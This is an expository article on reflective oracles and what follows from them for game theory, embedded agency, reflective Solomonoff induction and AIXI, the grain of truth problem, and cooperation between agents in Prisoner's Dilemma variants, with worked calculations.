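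With n queries, the game has n(2B + 1) players. For example, the machine from the previous section twice makes the query about itself with threshold ½, and outputs 1 only if both answers are 0. Its game has one main player, two copies and two auxiliary players. The main player's payoff for action 0 is ½. Its payoff for action 1 is 1 if both copies choose 0, and 0 otherwise. If each copy chooses 1 with probability x, the expected payoff of action 1 is (1 − x)². In equilibrium this equals ½, so x ≈ 0.29, as found earlier.

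This proof relies only on Nash's theorem that finite games have equilibria, rather than on a fixed-point theorem in infinitely many dimensions. It also shows that any algorithm for finding Nash equilibria can compute the oracle's answers.

### Are the players still special?

Fallenstein and colleagues present their result as a foundation for game theory that does not treat players as special. An agent in their model needs a counterfactual world program and an oracle but no list of players, and its opponents can be anywhere inside that program. Benya_Fallenstein's earlier post made the slightly more cautious claim that such a foundation need not treat players as special, "or at least not to the degree that classical game theory does".

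The agent's own place in the world still needs special treatment. The paper assumes that each agent has a counterfactual world program, which identifies the point where its action enters the world. If the world contains two copies of the agent, for example, someone has to decide whether the action replaces the output of one copy or both. jessicata mentions a first attempt to define an agent that treats its decision as determining what its copies do, but considers the attempt unsatisfactory because it covers only exact copies.

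The idea of treating other players as part of the world predates reflective oracles. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker wrote in 1996 that other agents' acts are "just facts about an uncertain world" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, 2015). But this idea alone does not lead to Nash equilibria. In the coordination game, if the first player expects the second to choose 0, and the second expects the first to choose 1, each makes the best reply to what it expects and both get nothing. Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger showed in 1995 that two rational players do play a Nash equilibrium if each is right about what the other will do. Critics ask how players who move simultaneously could come to have correct beliefs about each other's choices.

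In the 2015 model, the beliefs are correct because everyone has the same oracle. If the first player in the coordination game used a reflective oracle that makes both players choose 1, and the second used one that makes both choose 0, they would miscoordinate. Each oracle would be right about players who use it, but each player's opponent would be using the other one. Wyeth and colleagues similarly call their own equilibrium results natural only "insofar as it is natural to supply players with a common reflective oracle". The theorem shows that agents can all predict one another correctly without contradiction, which the diagonal argument had put in doubt, but it doesn't explain how separate agents would come to agree on one set of predictions.

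The shared oracle also determines which equilibrium the agents play. The definition of a reflective oracle doesn't favour good equilibria, so in the coordination game both players may get ⅓ when they could each have had 1. A commenter on Benya_Fallenstein's post asked whether bargaining problems are therefore "outsourced" to the oracle. Fallenstein agreed that the choice of equilibrium is, but would not quite call each oracle a method of selecting equilibria, since an oracle doesn't distinguish between two methods that pick the same equilibrium.

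The commenter also asked about the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. Both get 1 if they both cooperate and 0 if they both defect, but each is better off defecting whatever the other does. Adding 1 to these payoffs and dividing by 3 fits them between 0 and 1, so cooperating lowers a player's own utility by ⅓. If action 1 is to cooperate, E outputs 1 with probability (−⅓ + 1)/2 = ⅓, regardless of the other player's strategy. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer 0, and both agents defect. Fallenstein confirmed this and added, "I'm not advocating this as a desirable feature."

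### Cooperative oracles

Doing better in the Prisoner's Dilemma requires a different decision procedure. A forum post, *Reflective Oracles and Superationality*, describes an agent that uses the oracle to estimate the probabilities of both players' actions. If a small change by both players would benefit both, the agent shifts its own probabilities slightly in that direction. An outcome is stable only if no such change exists, so the result in the Prisoner's Dilemma is close to *Pareto optimal*, where no alternative helps one player without hurting another. But this agent cooperates even with a program that always defects. A revised version defects if it would otherwise get less than it can guarantee itself. Agents that insist on a larger share can still defect against each other. In some games, two agents can also get stuck at a poor equilibrium because only a large change would help.

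Garrabrant (2017), in *Cooperative Oracles*, proposed selecting a better oracle as well. Suppose each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma uses binary search to find the probability that the other cooperates, then cooperates with that same probability. Any shared probability from 0 to 1 is then consistent. An ordinary reflective oracle could make that probability 0, but a cooperative oracle would make it 1, the best outcome for both. A cooperative oracle would still have to answer truthfully about what each program does, so it could not make the causal agents of the 2015 paper cooperate. But it could lead them to the best equilibrium of the coordination game.

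A follow-up post, *Cooperative Oracles: Nonexploited Bargaining*, lets each player specify a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. Each set must come from a rule that has a closed graph and gives the player a non-empty, convex set of acceptable responses to any strategies. Kakutani's theorem then guarantees an outcome that is fair to everyone, and the procedure picks a Pareto-optimal one among these.

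In one example, each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma thinks it should get 1.1 and the other 0.8. If it gets less than 1.1, it wants the other's payoff to fall below 0.8 by a tenth of the shortfall. These demands conflict, but the best outcome that both accept gives each player a payoff of u = 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − u), or about 0.77. This is less than the 1 each would get from full cooperation, but much more than each would get if both defected.

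Applying this to a single oracle for all machines is harder. Every machine with a utility function has a counterpart with the opposite one, so any change that helps the first hurts the second, and every oracle is Pareto optimal. *Stratified Pareto Optima and Almost Stratified Pareto Optima*, another post in the series, addresses this by recording which players depend on which. A spectator who wants two prisoners to defect depends on them, but not vice versa, so the procedure chooses the prisoners' outcome without using the spectator's preferences.

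With infinitely many players, even this kind of optimum may not exist. The post describes an endless line of players who all want to output 1 with high probability. Each player may choose its probability freely if the player before it has probability 0, and otherwise must use half of that player's probability. If every player has probability 0, any of them could do better by switching to 1. If some player is the first with a probability above 0, the player just before it could do better by switching to 1. The post therefore also allows limits of optimal outcomes, which include the outcome where every player has probability 0.

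The definition of dependence is also fragile. A commenter imagined that the spectator must choose one of the prisoners to receive a bonus of 10⁻¹⁰. The prisoners' utilities now depend on the spectator, so its preferences count in full, and mutual defection is acceptable again. According to the reply, the group had not found a way to deal with this.

Moving from strategies to oracles raises another difficulty, because the existence proof assumes that each player's set of possible responses is convex, and the responses that different reflective oracles produce need not form a convex set. Suppose a player asks whether a fair coin lands heads with probability above ½. A reflective oracle may answer 1 with any probability x. The player makes move 3 if the answer is 0. If the answer is 1, it repeats the query and makes move 1 if the second answer is 1 or move 2 if it is 0. The three moves have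 probabilities x², x(1 − x) and 1 − x. An oracle with x = 1 always leads to move 1, and one with x = 0 always leads to move 3, but no oracle gives an even mixture of the two, because any x strictly between 0 and 1 also gives move 2 some probability. Requiring strategies to change continuously with the other players' probabilities avoids this problem, but it excludes exact best replies, which in Matching Pennies switch abruptly between heads and tails when the other player's probability of heads crosses ½.

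*Distributed Cooperation* describes how the players themselves could find a Pareto-optimal outcome. The procedure divides the possible strategies into small cells, and the players rule out cells, starting with those they like least, until one is left. A commenter found a flaw in judging each cell by its midpoint. The procedure could settle on payoffs of (2, 2, 3) because the midpoint of another cell gives (100, 100, 2.9999999), which is very slightly worse for the third player. A point near that midpoint gives (100, 100, 3). Making the cells smaller does not guarantee an improvement. The post's author suggested a weaker goal, which is to find an outcome with no alternative that makes every player better off by more than a small amount.

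Garrabrant stopped the series because a coauthor was turning it into a formal paper. A reader later asked about the paper after failing to find it, and Garrabrant replied that another researcher had taken over the work.

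## Can agents with a reflective oracle learn about a world that contains others like them?

The agents in the 2015 theorems start with a program that describes their world, and they choose only once. A learner has to find out what its world is like. It starts with a prior probability for each of many hypotheses and updates these probabilities as evidence comes in. If the world contains other learners, at least one hypothesis has to describe them, but the best-known ideal learner has no such hypothesis.

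### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Solomonoff induction is an ideal method for predicting the next bit of a sequence. Its hypotheses are all the programs that could generate the sequence, with or without coin flips. A hypothesis μ has prior weight 2^−K(μ), where K(μ) is the length in bits of its shortest description, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. The predictor ξ is the weighted average, or *mixture*, of all the hypotheses, and Bayes' rule updates the weights after each bit.

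Suppose the true hypothesis μ has a 100-bit description. Then ξ gives every string at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the probability that μ gives it. A predictor that gave probability p to the bit that came up has a loss of log₂(1/p) on that bit, which is 0 if it was certain of the bit and 1 if it gave it probability ½. The total loss of ξ exceeds that of μ by at most 100, however long the sequence, and the predictions of ξ converge to those of μ.

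Because of the halting problem, no program can list exactly the hypotheses that always produce another bit, so the class includes programs that may get stuck, and their probabilities can add up to less than 1. A program can approximate ξ's probability for a string from below by running more and more hypotheses for longer and longer. ξ shares this property with every hypothesis in the class, so it belongs to its own class. But its forecast of the next bit is a ratio of two such probabilities, and an estimate of a ratio can rise or fall at any time. Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that these forecasts are in general only limit-computable. A deterministic oracle does not help, because it also enlarges the class of hypotheses, and machines with that oracle cannot compute the forecasts of the best predictor for the larger class.

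Marcus Hutter's AIXI turns the predictor into an agent. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are environments, which are programs that produce observations and rewards in response to actions. It chooses the action with the highest expected total reward under the mixture, giving later rewards less weight. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out that the mixture belongs to AIXI's class of environments, but AIXI itself is not even limit-computable. An environment that contains a second AIXI is therefore not among the first AIXI's hypotheses, so the guarantee of convergence no longer applies.

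### A class that contains its own predictor

In 2015 Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Taylor described versions of Solomonoff induction and AIXI whose hypotheses are machines with a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues developed the idea a year later. Their class of hypotheses contains the completion of every oracle machine. The completion distributes any probability that the machine doesn't halt among the outputs, so the probabilities for every machine in the class add up to 1, and nobody has to determine which machines halt.

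This class contains its own mixture. To predict the next observation, the machine that computes the mixture needs the current weight of each hypothesis, which is its prior weight times the probability it assigned to the history so far, divided by the probability the mixture assigned to that history. The machine finds the divisor by querying the oracle about itself, which is not circular because the queries only concern shorter histories.

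The class of oracle machines also contains an optimal strategy for every environment in the class, which the 2015 paper had stated without proof. A machine can estimate the value of an action by planning m steps ahead, because the rewards after step m can add at most a known amount, which shrinks to 0 as m grows. To choose between two actions, it queries the oracle as the one-shot agents do, and the answer may be random if the actions are equally good. Leike and colleagues note that a deterministic optimal strategy also always exists, but machines with the oracle typically cannot compute it.

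Reflective AIXI, which plans with this mixture, is therefore a machine on its own list. Each such agent can consider the hypothesis that its world contains several of them.

### Learning part of a pattern

Some sequences have a regular part and a part that no hypothesis describes. Suppose every even bit repeats the bit before it, and the odd bits follow no computable rule. An ideal predictor should learn the even bits, but Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane constructed a sequence of this kind on which ordinary Solomonoff induction fails, using its forecasts to choose the odd bits. At infinitely many even positions, the probability it gives to the correct bit stays below a fixed number less than 1. A normalized version, whose probabilities add up to 1, does learn the pattern.

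Kusum proves that the reflective predictor ξ also learns to predict the repeats at even positions, whatever the odd bits are. Let ν be a hypothesis that copies ξ's forecasts at odd positions and predicts a repeat with certainty at even positions. A machine with the oracle can compute ξ's forecasts, so ν belongs to the class, and ξ's total log loss exceeds ν's by at most some constant c, measured in bits. Their losses are equal at odd positions and ν has no loss at even positions, so ξ's total loss at even positions is at most c. If c is 100, ξ can give the correct even bit a probability of ½ or less at most 100 times, and this probability converges to 1. The argument does not work for the ordinary predictor, because a hypothesis built from its limit-computable forecasts may lie outside its class.

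The theorem also covers rules that give only a probability, or a range of probabilities, for certain bits. Lattimore and his coauthors asked whether the normalized ordinary predictor can learn probabilistic rules, and that question remains open. Results like these matter when another agent controls part of the data. For example, a predictor may have to learn how to label examples that an adversary picks.

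### The grain of truth problem

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game forever without knowing each other's strategies. Each player starts with a prior over the others' strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule, and plays a best reply to its beliefs. They proved that play eventually comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy. The theorem requires a *grain of truth*, meaning that each player's prior gives positive weight to the strategies the others actually use. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best replies of players who are unsure which strategies in the class they face.

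Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The grim trigger strategy g_t cooperates until round t, or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. If a player believes that its opponent uses one of these strategies, its best reply is to cooperate for as long as the opponent seems unlikely to defect soon. Once either player has defected, the opponent will defect forever, so the best reply is to do the same. This reply is itself a grim trigger, so it belongs to the same class of strategies.

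Adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, breaks this property. After a round in which both players defect, every strategy in the enlarged class defects again. But if the opponent may well be playing tit-for-tat, a patient player does better to cooperate once to restore cooperation, and no strategy in the class does this. Adding the missing reply changes what the players believe, which changes their best replies, and the new replies may again be missing. Meulemans and colleagues conclude that the class must be a fixed point of this process.

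Some theorems seemed to rule out any large solution. John Nachbar proved that in games like Matching Pennies no class can meet all of these conditions:

- Players learn to predict each other.
- Simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping the names of the actions, give another strategy in the class.
- Every randomizing strategy has a deterministic counterpart in the class, which only takes actions that the original gives more than some fixed probability.
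- Each player always has a nearly best reply in the class.

Wyeth and colleagues show that some strategies in the reflective class have no deterministic counterpart in the class. Consider a strategy that in round t asks the oracle what the t-th machine on the list will do, and then does the opposite. Any deterministic strategy in the class is also on the list. If it is the K-th machine, then in round K it takes an action that the first strategy never takes in that round.

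Dean Foster and Peyton Young found another obstacle. Suppose someone adds a tiny random amount to each payoff in Matching Pennies. A rational player randomizes only if both actions have exactly the same expected value, and the probability of that is now 0. The players therefore act deterministically, and they cannot both predict each other and reply rationally. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their class is countable and does not allow payoffs to change by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also complete machines that never halt in a way that makes the two expected values exactly equal.

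Leike and colleagues presented their class as a solution to the problem in 2016. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, write that it "did not fully correctly formulate or prove" a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's version. Leike and colleagues had stated that the 1993 theorem applied to their Bayesian agents, but they neither proved this nor constructed the class of strategies the theorem requires. They had also said that the players must know the others are Bayesian, which is unnecessary.

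The later paper fills the gap for known games. It constructs a strategy ζ in the reflective class. For each strategy in the class, ζ gives every sequence of actions at least a fixed fraction of the probability that strategy gives it. Each player uses ζ as its model of every opponent. The best reply to these beliefs is in the class, so ζ gives it positive weight, and Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. The players must know their own payoffs and see one another's actions. In repeated Matching Pennies, players who care little about the future end up choosing heads with probability close to ½, even though a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best reply and so never needs to randomize.

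### When the players do not know the game

A grain of truth is not enough if the players also have to learn the rules. Leike and colleagues show this with two Bayesian agents who play Matching Pennies without knowing the game, or even that another player exists. The first agent, which wins if the coins match, plays heads, heads, tails over and over, while the second always plays heads. The first agent's average reward is ⅔ and the second's is ⅓.

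The first agent could win every round by always playing heads, and the second could win every round by playing the opposite of the first agent's pattern. But each has a *dogmatic prior*, which gives very high weight to the hypothesis that any departure from its current pattern leads to a reward of 0 forever. Both ⅔ and ⅓ are better than 0, so neither agent ever departs from its pattern, and neither sees any evidence against the hypothesis. Play never approaches an equilibrium, even though both priors give positive weight to the true environment. Kalai and Lehrer's players avoid this because they know their own payoffs.

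Thompson sampling overcomes a dogmatic prior by exploring. The agent draws one hypothesis at random, using its current probabilities, and acts as if that hypothesis were true. It continues for long enough to cover most of the weight of its future rewards, then draws again. An agent with a dogmatic prior will eventually draw a hypothesis that makes it depart from its usual behavior. If it still receives rewards afterwards, this refutes the dogmatic hypothesis.

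This strategy is *asymptotically optimal*, meaning that the expected difference between its value and the best value the agent could still achieve shrinks to 0. Leike and colleagues prove that if every player's strategy has this property for the reflective class of environments, then for every ε > 0 the probability that a given player is within ε of its best reply converges to 1. The players therefore converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium in any computable game, including games that never repeat. They need not play well in situations that never arise, because they cannot learn about them.

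Optimality here is relative to the agent's current situation. If an action destroys all future rewards, an agent that tries it still satisfies the definition afterwards, because nothing better remains available. A Bayesian agent avoids actions it thinks are this dangerous, which is why it may fail to learn.

Wyeth and colleagues repeat the convergence theorem with a stricter condition on the prior. Their proof requires weights that add up to 1 and that a machine can compute to any desired precision. Solomonoff's weights add up to less than 1, so an agent that used them might fail to draw any hypothesis and never act.

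### Agents that predict their own actions

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) ask for a theory of agents that are part of their world. AIXI is like someone playing a video game, who affects the game's world only through a controller and observes it only on a screen. An embedded agent has no such fixed boundary. It is smaller than its world, can reason about and change itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. Demski and Garrabrant say that reflective oracles let an agent reason about other agents in the same way it reasons about the rest of its environment, but object that such agents still need unlimited computing power and therefore know every consequence of their beliefs.

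Reflective AIXI also keeps the boundary between itself and its environment. Its hypotheses describe what follows from each action, but not which action it will take. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, adds a second mixture that predicts the agent's own future actions. The agent chooses the best next action, assuming it will then behave as predicted. Self-AIXI's convergence results require a class of strategies that includes the agent, but Catt and colleagues did not construct one. Wyeth and colleagues show that the reflective class meets this requirement.

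Meulemans and colleagues combine the two mixtures into one. Their hypotheses are *universes*, which generate the agent's actions as well as its observations. The agent updates its beliefs after each of its own actions, so that action can be evidence about the rest of the world, including other agents. It follows evidential decision theory, choosing the action that would lead it to expect the best outcome.

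This makes a difference in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent plays against a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose the agent gives probability α to the hypothesis that its opponent is an exact copy, and probability 1 − α to the hypothesis that its opponent chooses independently and cooperates with probability q.

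| Agent's action | Probability that the opponent cooperates | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| cooperate | α + (1 − α)q | 2α + 2(1 − α)q |
| defect | (1 − α)q | 1 + 2(1 − α)q |

The evidential agent expects 2α − 1 more from cooperating than from defecting, so it cooperates if α is above ½. A causal agent does not treat its own action as evidence, so it assigns the same probability r to the opponent cooperating whether it cooperates or defects itself. It expects 2r from cooperating and 1 + 2r from defecting, so it always defects.

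In the repeated version, Meulemans and colleagues consider two identical agents who do not know they are identical and who care only about the current round. If α is below ½, both start by defecting. Each round in which their actions match is evidence that they are copies. Let m be the probability that a randomly drawn strategy would have defected in every round so far. The odds that the opponent is a copy have risen from α/(1 − α) to α/((1 − α)m), and the agents start cooperating once these odds exceed 1. If α is 0.2, they switch when m falls below ¼ and cooperate from then on. If the prior favours constant defection so strongly that m never falls that far, they defect forever.

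The outcome therefore depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue that simplicity favors a high α, because describing one program that runs twice takes about half as many bits as describing two different programs of similar length. If the agent's strategy and its environment are instead independent under the prior, their agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

The decision rule matters just as much, since the causal agents of the 2015 paper defect under every reflective oracle. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential rule partly because it makes cooperation possible, and partly because current AI models also estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent causal interventions. Neither reason would persuade a causal decision theorist, who would reply that the agent's choice does not change what the copy does. The calculation shows what evidential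 agents will do, but it does not settle the dispute between the two theories.

### Can a real program come close to these agents?

Leike and colleagues call their solution "purely theoretical" but expect that it can lead to practical methods. The Thompson-sampling strategies that converge to equilibrium in every computable game are limit-computable, because some reflective oracles are. A program can therefore approximate these strategies, but the convergence theorem does not cover an agent that must act on a preliminary answer to meet a deadline. Resource-limited reflective oracles are computable, but their guarantees hold only within the resource limit.

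Wyeth and colleagues use computability theory "only as a conceptual tool" for a problem in game theory. They ask whether the grain of truth property could be a reasonable assumption about people, and think limit-computability is enough to make this "at least distantly plausible". People have limited computing power, roughly equal to that of the people they predict, so their reasoning about each other has to stop somewhere. A reflective oracle is one model of how it stops. An agent can also use the oracle in a world where nothing else does, because the class of hypotheses includes every computable environment.

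Meulemans and colleagues reduce the amount of planning in their simplest agent, which looks one step ahead and uses predictions of its own behaviour to estimate what will happen after that. As it learns to predict its own improved choices, each new choice builds on the earlier improvements, and under additional assumptions the agent converges to one that plans without limit. They compare the agent to AI systems built on models that predict both actions and observations. Such a system could carry out the short planning step, but it would have to use a trained model instead of the mixture over all computable universes, and the theorems give no guarantee for trained models.
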